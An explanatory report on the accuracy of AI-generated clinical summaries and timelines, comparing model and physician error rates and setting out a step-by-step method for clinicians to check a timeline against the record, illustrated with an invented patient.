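The studies of GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) tested ten models in *Synthetic Hospital*, including GPT 5.3, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and other teaching material. They decided each patient's diagnoses and findings before a model wrote the notes, so they could check summaries against a complete list of facts, which is not available for real records.

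For 200 of these patients, all ten models had hallucination rates below 1%, but they left out between 45% (Opus 4.6) and 62% (Gemma 3) of the key findings. When asked to summarize for a particular specialty, the models omitted 47–79% of the relevant findings, and the highest hallucination rate was 3.8%.

The models scored between 0.39 and 0.55 out of 1 on this scale, which rewards completeness and penalises irrelevant findings. Seven physicians wrote summaries for 13 of the patients and averaged 0.05. The list of key findings is far more detailed than anything a doctor would normally write, so the models' scores do not mean that half of what a doctor needs is missing. One fictional patient, for example, is admitted with a hyperosmolar crisis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the researchers class his polyuria (passing large amounts of urine) as a key finding. A doctor who has written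 down the diagnosis would probably see no reason to add one of its usual symptoms.

The low hallucination rates are more encouraging, but the fictional records are also tidier than real ones. They contain no deliberate contradictions or documentation errors, so the models never had to handle conflicting notes.

### How human authors compare

Doctors' summaries have errors too, so a fair comparison has to check them the same way. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports the best test of this kind. For each of 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, the researchers compared the physician's account in the discharge summary with one GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the accounts without knowing who had written them and scored harm from 0 (none) to 7 (potential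 for death).

| Average | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per account | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per account | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per account | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per account | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of a single error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole account | 0.84 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo's individual errors were no more dangerous than the physicians', but it made more of them, which may be why its accounts scored higher for overall harm. Both average scores were below 1, the level for inconvenience or mild distress, but six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm. Of those errors, all five of the physicians' and five of the model's six were omissions.

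The difference in hallucinations is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been things they knew about the patient but had not recorded in earlier notes. The reviewers had no clear preference overall. They found GPT-4 Turbo's accounts more concise and the physicians' more comprehensive.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a British study by Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), found the opposite pattern for omissions, with GPT-4 less likely than GPs to leave out important information. Seven GPs wrote fictional records for 70 patients, each record covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a GP each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other GPs rated both summaries. The raters agreed that 92% of the GPs' summaries were free of superfluous detail, compared with only about 40%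 of GPT-4's. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the GPs', and gave the GPs' summaries a slightly higher overall mark (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00).

The raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the marks. The records were also short, taking a GP a median of seven minutes to read. A model that omits little from ten consultations may omit much more from a record of several hundred notes.

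Emergency physicians also leave things out when they write in a hurry. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the single sentence an emergency doctor writes to introduce a patient's history. Twenty-one physicians compared the original sentences from 99 visits with versions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They rated GPT-4o's sentences higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). In their comments, they said the doctors showed more sense of context but occasionally omitted key details.

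The comparison somewhat favours the model because the raters judged both sentences against the notes that had been available to GPT-4o. The original doctor had also spoken to the patient, so a true detail from that conversation could look like a mistake.

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written consultation notes averaged one error and four omissions each. In their own experiment, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

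### How a small alteration can mislead

Inaccuracies are less common than omissions in all of these counts, but they can be harder to notice because most of the statement is correct. For example, the summary by Epic's tool listed one heart patient's severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "moderate".

Suppose this patient comes to a clinic short of breath. Severe stenosis with symptoms usually leads to an assessment for a new valve, while moderate stenosis usually calls for monitoring with repeat scans. A doctor who trusts the summary may therefore look for the cause of the breathlessness in the lungs and wait until the next routine scan to check the valve. Nothing else in the summary would alert her to the error, since the patient does have aortic stenosis and does see a cardiologist.

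The emergency department summaries contained similar changes. In one, GPT-4 reported a positive result on an eye-movement test that helps doctors recognise a stroke in dizzy patients, although the result was negative. In another, it described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. An emergency physician scored the potential harm of every error, and inaccuracies had the highest average score (0.70 out of 7), followed by omissions (0.67) and hallucinations (0.42). This is weak evidence that inaccuracies are potentially the most harmful, because there were only ten of them.

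A model can also report an event correctly and invent the reason for it. In one of Shemtob and colleagues' records, a GP increased a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. GPT-4 wrote that the increase was "due to worsening control". The patient had not yet had the blood test that would have shown this. A doctor who believed the summary might think the diabetes was progressing and add a second drug.

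### How omissions arise

Some facts are missing because the model never received them. The clearest example is the token limit on Epic's early tool. Even with newer models, developers may restrict what the software reads, partly to reduce computing costs. Golchini and colleagues supplied only the latest note of each type from the patient's most recent hospital admission, up to seven in all, and had GPT-4o choose the ones relevant to the patient's complaint. GPT-4o used about half of them. An operation from an earlier admission could appear in the summary only if one of those notes mentioned it.

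Letting the software search the record doesn't necessarily help. Park and colleagues found that GPT 5.3's summaries scored 0.34 out of 1 when it was given the relevant parts of each chart, but 0.14 when it had to find the information with search tools. Most of the drop seems to come from working in many steps, because the model scored only 0.20 when it worked that way but already had the chart. Sessions that ended without a usable answer scored zero, so part of the drop reflects summaries that were never produced.

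Other facts are stored outside the documents that the software reads. Williams and colleagues used only the first emergency doctor's note from each visit, so the software had no access to advice that a specialist had recorded separately. Laboratory results and prescriptions are often stored in tables, so a summary made from notes alone can't include a dangerously high potassium result unless a doctor has mentioned it in a note.

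A draft can also omit facts recorded after it was written. In Stanford's trial, the software emailed its drafts to doctors overnight, so a draft would not mention bacteria in a patient's blood that the laboratory reported at nine the next morning. A reviewer who compared the draft only with the notes it came from would not notice the omission. She would notice it only by comparing the draft with the record as it stands when she signs.

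Even when the model has the right documents, its prompt may not suit the reader. Epic's tool used the same prompt at every site, and Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions, because emergency doctors and GPs look for different things. One physician reviewing a patient for a colonoscopy got a list that included bunions and chickenpox. Another noticed that a summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder that had led to changes in the patient's medicines, and wondered whether the model was biased against reporting women's symptoms.

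Better prompts can greatly reduce omissions. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments with consultation notes, successive rewrites of one prompt reduced major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none. The transcripts were short, and doctors counted the errors after each rewrite, which gave feedback that a hospital doesn't get if it just switches on a supplier's standard prompt.

Finally, a model may read a fact but misjudge its importance. This is probably why Epic's tool left out the kidney transplant assessment. GPT-4's emergency department summaries most often left out examination findings, such as a heart murmur or a cut. One summary omitted a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. Two omissions could have led to permanent harm. One was that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other was a measurement of the pressure inside a patient's eye.

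Longer summaries would include some of these facts, but they would also contain more of the superfluous detail that Shemtob and colleagues' raters disliked, and give the reviewer more to check. Which facts belong in a summary also depends on the reader. A bad reaction to an anaesthetic twenty years ago matters a great deal to a team preparing the patient for surgery, but hardly at all to a GP treating the same patient's rash.

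## Checking a timeline against the record, step by step

Regulators and health services agree that clinicians must check what the software writes, though much of their guidance concerns AI scribes. CPSO Dialogue, published by Ontario's medical regulator, holds physicians responsible for ensuring that a scribe's notes are accurate and complete. Guidance for the NHS in England requires staff to check and correct scribes' output before it goes into the record, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) covers AI tools of all kinds and requires clinicians to confirm the "accuracy and completeness" of any record that they, their colleagues or their patients will act on.

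None of this guidance explains how to compare a timeline with several hundred notes. The six steps below combine the guidance with research on timeline errors. No trial has tested the sequence as a whole, and some steps are based only on reasoning.

### An invented patient

Mr Hall is an invented patient, aged 76. He has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and lead to a stroke. For seven years he took apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting). In May 2026 he bled after a colonoscopy, and the hospital stopped the apixaban. On 22 May he sees a GP who has never met him. She has to decide whether he should restart it, weighing the risk of another bleed against the risk of a stroke.

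His record is long, but the decision depends mainly on five documents.

| Date | Document | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2019 | Cardiology letter | "New atrial fibrillation. Had a stroke in 2011, full recovery. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily today." |
| 7 May 2026 | Colonoscopy report | "Removed one 15 mm polyp and sent it for biopsy. Rest of colon normal. Restart apixaban on 9 May." |
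| 15 May 2026 | Discharge letter | "Came in on 12 May bleeding from the polyp site. We clipped it. Past history: atrial fibrillation, stroke. He had restarted apixaban on 9 May; we stopped it on 12 May. GP to decide about resuming." |
| 19 May 2026 | Pathology report | "Polyp taken 7 May. Benign." |
| 20 May 2026 | Note of a phone call | "Has been taking ibuprofen from the chemist for his knee since he came home." |

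The software produced this timeline on the evening of 19 May.

| | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March 2019 | Diagnosis of atrial fibrillation |
| 2 | 14 March 2019 | Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
| 3 | 7 May 2026 | Colonoscopy: one polyp, diverticular disease |
| 4 | 9 May 2026 | Restarted apixaban after colonoscopy |
| 5 | 12 May 2026 | Hospital admission with rectal bleeding |
| 6 | 12 May 2026 | Stroke |
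| 7 | 15 May 2026 | Discharge home |
| 8 | 19 May 2026 | Biopsy of colon polyp: benign |

The timeline is easy to believe. It describes a man with diverticular disease (small pouches in the bowel wall, which can bleed) who bled and had a stroke while taking apixaban. He is actually taking no anticoagulant, but a GP who accepted the timeline might conclude that apixaban had failed to prevent the stroke and consider a different drug.

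### 1. Find out which documents the timeline covers, and up to what date

A timeline can't include facts from documents that the software never read. The NHS discharge summary tool drafts from the patient's record at the trust using it, according to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, so an operation at another hospital may be missing. Some of the history may exist only on paper. The Royal College of Physicians (2026) says around 6% of acute NHS trusts still rely on paper records.

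A general chat tool summarizes only the records the user gives it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two such tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Staff there enter the clinical information themselves along with their instructions, so a doctor who pastes in four letters gets a summary of only those four.

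The software may also have read a fact without displaying it. One kind of pre-visit summary from Oracle, which supplies record software to hospitals, shows five items per section until the reader selects "See More", according to Oracle's *Summaries*. A reader who doesn't select it could mistake the first five items for the full list.

The best evidence on checking the dates a summary covers comes from *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026). All five authors work for Careology, which makes the cancer care app they tested. Patients use the app to log symptoms, medicines, weight, temperature and mood, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarises the entries for clinicians. Nineteen people, including specialist nurses and physiotherapists from Guy's and St Thomas' in London, compared summaries with the patients' data and rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

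Most ratings were 4 or 5, but summaries that clinicians criticised as outdated scored only 2.5 to 3, among the lowest in the study. The company traced the problem to the display, which did not clearly show what period the data covered. This was a small study of a patient app rather than hospital records, and the company was assessing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate this fault.

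If a tool doesn't show the date range of the records it used, the reviewer can compare the last entry in the timeline with the newest documents in the record. This is only a rough guide, because the software may have processed a recent letter without adding anything from it to the timeline.

Mr Hall's timeline covers documents up to 19 May, so his GP knows she has to look separately at the three days before the appointment.

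### 2. Before reading the timeline, list what it must contain

The list should be short and specific to the decision. Mr Hall's GP needs to know:

- whether he is taking an anticoagulant now
- where the bleeding came from, and whether anyone treated it
- whether he has had a stroke, and when
- which other medicines he takes that could cause bleeding
- his latest blood count and kidney function, which can affect the choice of drug and dose

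The list comes first because a timeline doesn't show what it has left out. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output over one's own judgement. It distinguishes between acting on incorrect information and failing to act because the tool missed something. Checking the statements in a timeline guards only against the first of these errors.

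A list should help most when the clinician doesn't know the patient. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, point out that a summary of many years' notes is often a clinician's first introduction to a patient. She has no earlier knowledge of the patient to check it against, so she may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a mistake.

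The list may have to change during the appointment. Oracle gives the example of a pre-visit summary limited to a patient's urinary tract infections. If the patient then mentions chest pain, the summary that was adequate for the booked appointment is no longer enough.

This step is based on reasoning. The guidance cited here doesn't call for a list, and these studies didn't test one. In Mr Hall's case, this step helps immediately because the timeline mentions rectal bleeding but not where the blood came from.

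### 3. Check the statements that could do the most harm

The reviewer should start with allergies, anticoagulants, current drugs and doses, diagnoses, and pending results, because mistakes in these can change treatment the same day and she may not have time to check everything.

A study of AI scribes gives some support for this order. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial products. Doctors rated false statements as severe more often than omissions (18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of inaccuracies, compared with 5.3% of omissions). But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who stops after this step will miss many severe errors.

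Clinicians should check each statement against the document closest to the event. For a colonoscopy finding, that is the report by the doctor who did the colonoscopy. A later letter may only repeat what someone else wrote, including any mistakes. For medicines, clinicians need both the current prescription list and the latest discharge letter, because either one may be out of date.

For medicines, clinicians also need to check whether the patient is still taking them. Entry 4 in Mr Hall's timeline is true, since he did restart apixaban on 9 May, and a source link from that entry would lead to a sentence in the record that confirms it. The error is that the timeline leaves out that the hospital stopped the drug on 12 May. The GP finds this by opening the discharge letter.

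She then checks the diagnosis of diverticular disease against the colonoscopy report, which describes the rest of the colon as normal. The diagnosis is a hallucination, but it is believable because the condition is common at Mr Hall's age. Similarly, Draper and colleagues found that in a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician hadn't made, typically benign enlargement of the prostate.

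The timeline doesn't include any allergies, but Mr Hall may still have some, so the GP has to look in the part of the record where staff enter them.

A missing or doubtful dose may also be a reason to return to step 1. When clinicians in the Careology evaluation complained about dosing, the overall score fell to 2 out of 5. Ahmad and colleagues found that the model had never received the medicine information the clinicians expected to see, so they could not have found it by rereading the summary.

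### 4. Ask what each date refers to

The reviewer should check whether each date that affects her decision is the date of the event, the note or the result. She should be suspicious of a long-term illness that seems to begin on the day of an admission, and of a procedure with the same date as a laboratory report.

Entry 6 dates Mr Hall's stroke to 12 May 2026, the day he went into hospital. The discharge letter mentions a stroke only under past history, and the cardiology letter dates it to 2011. The software seems to have given an undated item the date of the admission. The correction matters because the stroke happened eight years before he first took apixaban, so it can't be evidence that the drug failed. The GP can also ask Mr Hall when he had his stroke, since most patients would know whether a stroke was recent, even though they can't settle every question about dates.

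Entry 8 dates the biopsy 19 May, but that is the date of the pathology report. The doctor removed the polyp on 7 May, five days before the bleeding began, which fits the hospital's finding that the blood came from that site. The date in entry 8 puts the removal after the bleeding began, which would rule out the removal as the cause. The GP might then blame the invented diverticular disease, which could bleed again, and decide against restarting apixaban.

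Clinicians need to ask a similar question about future events, because the plan may have changed or the date may have passed. In the Careology evaluation, one summary described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it.

The guidance cited here gives no specific advice on checking dates. The case for checking them comes from studies of errors, particularly CliniCIRCA, where nearly all the errors were in dates and time labels.

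### 5. Look in the places that omissions come from

The reviewer now returns to her list and looks for whatever the timeline hasn't answered. Since she can't search the whole record, she should go first to the places that software is most likely to have missed:

- documents that arrived after the timeline's last date
- laboratory results and prescriptions, if the software read only notes and letters
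- records from other hospitals, and anything on paper
- phone calls, nursing notes and other brief entries

Mr Hall's GP opens the documents from after 19 May and finds the note about ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can cause bleeding from the gut, and the risk is greater with an anticoagulant. This is probably her most urgent finding, since he may have taken a tablet that morning. She then looks up his blood count and kidney function in the laboratory results.

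In Draper and colleagues' study, the scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms patients had described. Draper and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to these. This advice may apply less well to a timeline made from old notes, because whoever wrote the notes may already have left the same things out.

Professional bodies have recognised that AI summaries can omit important information, but they haven't explained where to look for omissions. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), members of an NHS advisory group that includes the Royal College of GPs warned that the tool could lose clinically relevant information. The NHS team replied that several validation steps reduced this risk. Pulse Today reports that NHS guidance for GP practices lists "missing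 critical information" among the clinical hazards of AI products. The list of places above is therefore based on reasoning and on what studies have found about the causes of omissions.

The GP can stop when she has an answer from the record for each item on her list, or knows that the record doesn't contain one. This shows that the timeline isn't missing anything she thought to look for, but it may still be incomplete.

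### 6. Correct, sign or discard the draft, and report the error

The next step depends on whether the text will enter the record. If the timeline is only for reading before an appointment, the GP can close it and rely on what she has checked. She shouldn't paste parts of it into her own note, because that would make an unchecked statement permanent.

A draft needs correcting before it enters the record, because errors are harder to correct after filing, when other people may have copied them or acted on them. The Australian Commission advises clinicians to correct errors, save the version they have authorised and label it to show that AI was involved. Later readers can then see from the label that the text may contain the kinds of mistake software makes.

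Sometimes it is better to discard the draft than to correct it. Three of the eight entries in Mr Hall's timeline are wrong, and it lacks an important entry recording that a drug was stopped. The GP has already opened the documents she needs, so she could write a short, accurate history faster than correct this one. The guidance cited here sets no error threshold for discarding a draft. A reasonable rule is to discard it after one serious error in a current medicine, allergy or major diagnosis, unless the reviewer has time to check the rest.

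She should report the errors even though they did no harm. A common definition of a patient safety event, given by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026), includes omissions and anything with the potential to cause harm. The Australian Commission likewise asks clinicians to report near misses within their organisation. A useful report would include the incorrect entry, the passage that contradicts it, the date and time the software produced the timeline, and the software version. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to record which tools and versions they were using at any given time.

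Suppliers may have their own reporting routes, such as the phone numbers Oracle provides for problems that harm patient care. But a hospital also needs to receive these reports itself, and its system may not be set up to take them. The VA Office of Inspector General found that Veterans Affairs had no specific way to report AI errors and no labels to identify AI-generated text afterwards, so it could not easily detect patterns. After an early warning from the inspectors in January 2026, the department began working to let staff report AI-related events through its existing safety system.

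### What a read-through would have missed

Suppose the GP had only read Mr Hall's timeline carefully, without opening any documents.

| Error | Step that exposes it | Could a read-through raise doubts? |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of where the bleeding came from | 2 | Yes, if the reader wonders what bled |
| No mention that the hospital stopped apixaban | 3 | No |
| Invented diverticular disease | 3 | No |
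| Stroke in 2026 instead of 2011 | 4 | Perhaps, because he went home three days later |
| Biopsy on the date of its result | 4 | Perhaps, because there was no colonoscopy that day |
| No mention of ibuprofen | 5, after step 1 shows the gap | No |

A read-through can reveal entries that contradict each other or make little medical sense, but not false entries that fit the rest of the timeline or omissions that leave no obvious gap. Half the errors in this example are of the kinds a read-through would miss, including the two that matter most for Mr Hall's immediate safety, the stopped apixaban and the ibuprofen.

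William Small, a doctor at NYU Langone who led a study of AI-drafted summaries, warns that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct" (quoted in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Reading the discharge letter alone would have helped a great deal. It records that the apixaban was stopped, identifies the source of the bleeding, lists the stroke as past history, and shows that the polyp was gone before 12 May. If there is time to read only one document for a patient recently in hospital, the latest discharge letter is probably the best choice.

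### Full reading or targeted checking

Clinicians can sometimes read every note that a summary covers. A doctor signing the hospital course for a two-day stay can read all the notes from those two days. She has good reason to, because other clinicians will rely on what she signs.

Clinicians have to choose what to check in a long record. Draper and colleagues call a comprehensive review ideal but suggest focusing on the content most likely to be wrong or missing. Their advice is about a scribe's note of one consultation, which is far quicker to check in full than a ten-year timeline.

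The time a summary saves also limits how long a check can reasonably take. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, report that clinicians can spend up to a third of an encounter with a new patient reading and piecing together the record, and that AI summaries reduce this time by around 20%. In a 30-minute appointment, that is up to ten minutes of reading, of which a summary would save about two. Unless the 20% already allows for checking, a check of more than two minutes would take longer than the summary saved. The summary could still be worth having if it made the doctor's understanding more accurate.

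Clinicians seem to prefer targeted checking. Parambath and colleagues had 46 medical students and doctors try software that links every sentence of a summary to its source. The participants liked being able to check only the statements that were important or unexpected. However, the patients were fictional, two of the three authors work for a company called Abstractive Health, and the study measured how usable people found the software rather than how many errors they caught. Checking only unexpected statements would also have missed Mr Hall's diverticular disease, which is unremarkable in a man of 76.

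This leaves a conflict in the professional guidance. The Australian Commission makes clinicians responsible for completeness, with no exception for long records, but a targeted check can't establish completeness. A clinician who has done a targeted check can reduce the problem by recording which documents she relied on. For example, Mr Hall's GP could write "history from discharge letter of 15 May and colonoscopy report of 7 May". A later reader would then know which parts of the history she had confirmed.

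### Whether to read the record or the summary first

Reading the record first lets a clinician form her own view before the software influences it. If she has already seen that the hospital stopped apixaban, she will notice at once if the timeline omits this. But she has to find her way through the record without the help that the summary is largely meant to provide.

Starting with the summary is quicker and shows the clinician what to look for, but it may also keep her from looking for other things. If Mr Hall's GP started with his timeline, she might spend her few minutes looking for details of a recent stroke that never happened.

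A sensible compromise for an unfamiliar patient is to read the latest discharge letter and current medicines list, then the timeline, and then the sources for anything important. If the clinician knows the patient well, starting with the timeline is less risky because she can compare it with what she already knows. These suggestions are based on reasoning, since the guidance cited here doesn't recommend an order.

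Reading some of the record first may also help clinicians stay skilled at navigating records. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, compares clinicians who use AI with pilots after autopilot was introduced, when their job changed from flying the aircraft to monitoring it. The change at first led pilots to miss warnings, trust the system too much and lose some manual skill. Similarly, a doctor who only reads summaries may become slower at finding her way through a record, which she needs to do to check a summary.

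### When to do without the summary

A summary is unnecessary when the question has a single answer in a known place. To find out whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, a doctor should open the allergy list. A summary is also unnecessary when only a few documents matter and the doctor can read them in the time it would take to check a summary.

She should also avoid relying on a summary if she can't find out what it covers, because she can't tell whether a missing event didn't happen or was in a document the software didn't read. If she has no time to check even the current medicines in a summary, she would do better to use the few minutes she has to read the medicines list and the latest discharge letter. Those can be wrong too, but reading them directly avoids adding the software's errors.

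The Australian Commission advises clinicians to use only tools that their organisation has authorised or supplied, and to reconsider using a tool if they aren't satisfied with the evidence for its accuracy and safety. Patients may refuse the use of AI in their care. The Commission expects organisations to have a way to handle this, so a clinic that uses timelines still needs staff who can prepare for an appointment without one.

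## How many errors clinicians catch

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of a summary's errors that the reviewer finds. To calculate it, researchers have to know which errors the draft contained before the review, either by planting them or by comparing the unedited draft with the record. Most studies of AI-drafted summaries instead measure how much clinicians changed a draft or how good the edited version was, and both results can look reassuring when errors remain.

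### Edited hospital courses at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how clinicians check a record summary under working conditions. The researchers randomly chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two hospital course summaries, one written by the patient's own clinicians and one drafted by Epic's software using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

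Ten residents (doctors still in training) edited the accounts without being told who had written them. Each resident had 10 minutes to read the patient's record, excluding the discharge narrative, and three minutes to make each account complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, the study's word for hallucinations and other false entries. Eight hospitalists (senior doctors specialising in hospital care) then read the record for 10 minutes and compared the edited versions, also without being told who had written them. Two hospitalists judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

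Small and colleagues measured the editing by counting characters:

percentage edited = fewest character changes that turn the original into the edited version ÷ length of the longer version

The residents edited an average of 31.5% of the text in the model's accounts and 44.8% in the physicians'. They removed similar amounts from both but added much less to the model's (197 characters, against 359). Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's drafts were closer to the standard. That is plausible for completeness, since the residents found less to add, but the percentage edited is a poor measure of errors. Correcting "2026" to "2011" changes two characters, while rewriting a clumsy sentence changes dozens. Overlooked errors also lower the percentage, because the resident leaves that text unchanged.

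The hospitalists found the edited model accounts more complete than the physicians', with no clear difference in concision or cohesion, but they also found more confabulations in them. The physician's account had fewer confabulations in 52 of the 200 comparisons, the model's had fewer in 19, and there was no difference in 129. In 43 of the 52, the hospitalists rated the physician's account only slightly better. Nobody assessed whether the false statements could have harmed a patient.

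Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that a model's drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The study does show that false statements remain after a short check. But nobody counted the errors before the residents began checking, so the study gives no catch rate. The model's drafts may have contained more false statements to start with, and the residents may have removed the same share from both kinds of account.

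In a commentary in the same journal, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) accept that a realistic test needs some time limit, but suggest that 10 minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little for the residents to detect subtle errors. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week might well have done better. However, 10 minutes is nearly twice what US physicians spend on an average chart review, so many clinicians would have less time than the residents did.

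### Errors before and after review in an emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that gives error counts from before and after clinicians checked the documents. The researchers randomised 153 children to either discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

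Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors, the true rates are uncertain (roughly 61–93% for the additions and 13–48% for the abbreviations), but the ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Medical abbreviations are easy to misread. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* that "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a test of blood clotting) or "patient". A draft that turned "PT normal" into "physiotherapy assessment normal" would report an assessment that nobody had carried out. They instructed the model to spell out abbreviations, which makes a summary clearer for GPs and patients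 but gives the model more chances to make this mistake.

One possible reason for the difference is that a clinician who has just seen the child will notice a claim about something that didn't happen. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because she expects to see something there, and only the meaning has changed.

None of the errors left in the 117 final documents was rated as seriously consequential. However, only 58 of those documents began as AI drafts, and a sample of that size could contain no serious errors even if up to about 5% of such documents had them. The check was also easier than checking a timeline, because each document covered one recent visit that the clinician presumably remembered.

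### Planted errors in patient messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on a different kind of text, AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 drafts and edited them before "sending" them to fictional patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed 66.6% of these on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

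Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted messages. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught this error.

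At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would have counted those drafts as successfully checked.

The physicians liked the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use.

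These results don't transfer directly to timelines. A physician can find the errors in a message using medical knowledge and the message itself, because the child's symptoms are on the screen. To discover that a stroke listed under 2026 happened in 2011, she has to open the patient's record, so she might catch fewer errors in a timeline than in a message. However, she can look up a statement in a timeline, and a source link makes that quick, whereas a reply to a patient requires a judgement about what to advise. The physicians may also have been less careful than usual because nobody could come to harm.

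### Scores for whole summaries

A large study by Imperial College London has a headline result that is easy to mistake for evidence about checking. Doctors approved 92% of AI-generated discharge summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of summaries by clinicians. The paper behind it is Goldsmith and colleagues' *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, which JAMA Network Open published in November 2026. (Imperial's own account names a different journal, JMIR AI, where the team published an earlier and much smaller study.)

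The researchers used 1,294 real stays at five London hospitals. GPT-4o mini drafted summaries for 645 of them, and the other 649 kept the summaries clinicians had written at the time. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries rated them without knowing which ones the model had written. The tool's designers intend a clinician to edit each draft before signing it, but these doctors seem to have rated the drafts unedited. Neither Imperial nor Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, describes anyone editing them first.

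The study therefore measures the quality of drafts and gives no catch rate. A doctor's willingness to sign is a poor substitute for one, because an approved draft may still be unsafe as it stands. According to Yesil, 26.2% of the model's clinical summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. If that figure and the 92% approval rate cover the same drafts, at least 18% of the drafts had both a doctor's approval and a harm score of 3 or more (92 + 26.2 − 100). The doctors may have caught the problems in those drafts and meant that a minor change would fix them.

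Clinicians' own summaries did worse, with 45.1% scoring 3 or higher. The figures for follow-up plans were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for clinicians. If those results hold elsewhere, a hospital could get safer summaries even if its clinicians caught few of the model's errors. They may not, because the comparison at the University of California, San Francisco found more errors in the model's accounts than in the physicians', and the London patients had a median stay of only three days.

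Other researchers did have clinicians edit the drafts. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports on a Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. AI drafts that the physicians had edited scored higher than notes written by hand for correctness (4.38 out of 5, against 4.20) and completeness (4.23, against 4.03). But the drafts had scored 4.34 for completeness before editing. Some edits apparently removed useful information, so checking a draft can create omissions as well as correct them.

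*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, also found that edited drafts generally scored higher than documents written by hand. Its main analysis found no clear difference in the time taken. Results like these help a hospital decide whether drafting with AI is worthwhile, but a good average score doesn't rule out errors in individual documents, such as a wrong dose.

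### Wrong dates and wrong order

None of the studies described here tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong date planted in a timeline or two events deliberately put in the wrong order. They therefore give no catch rate for dating errors, which made up nearly all of the errors in the CliniCIRCA timelines.

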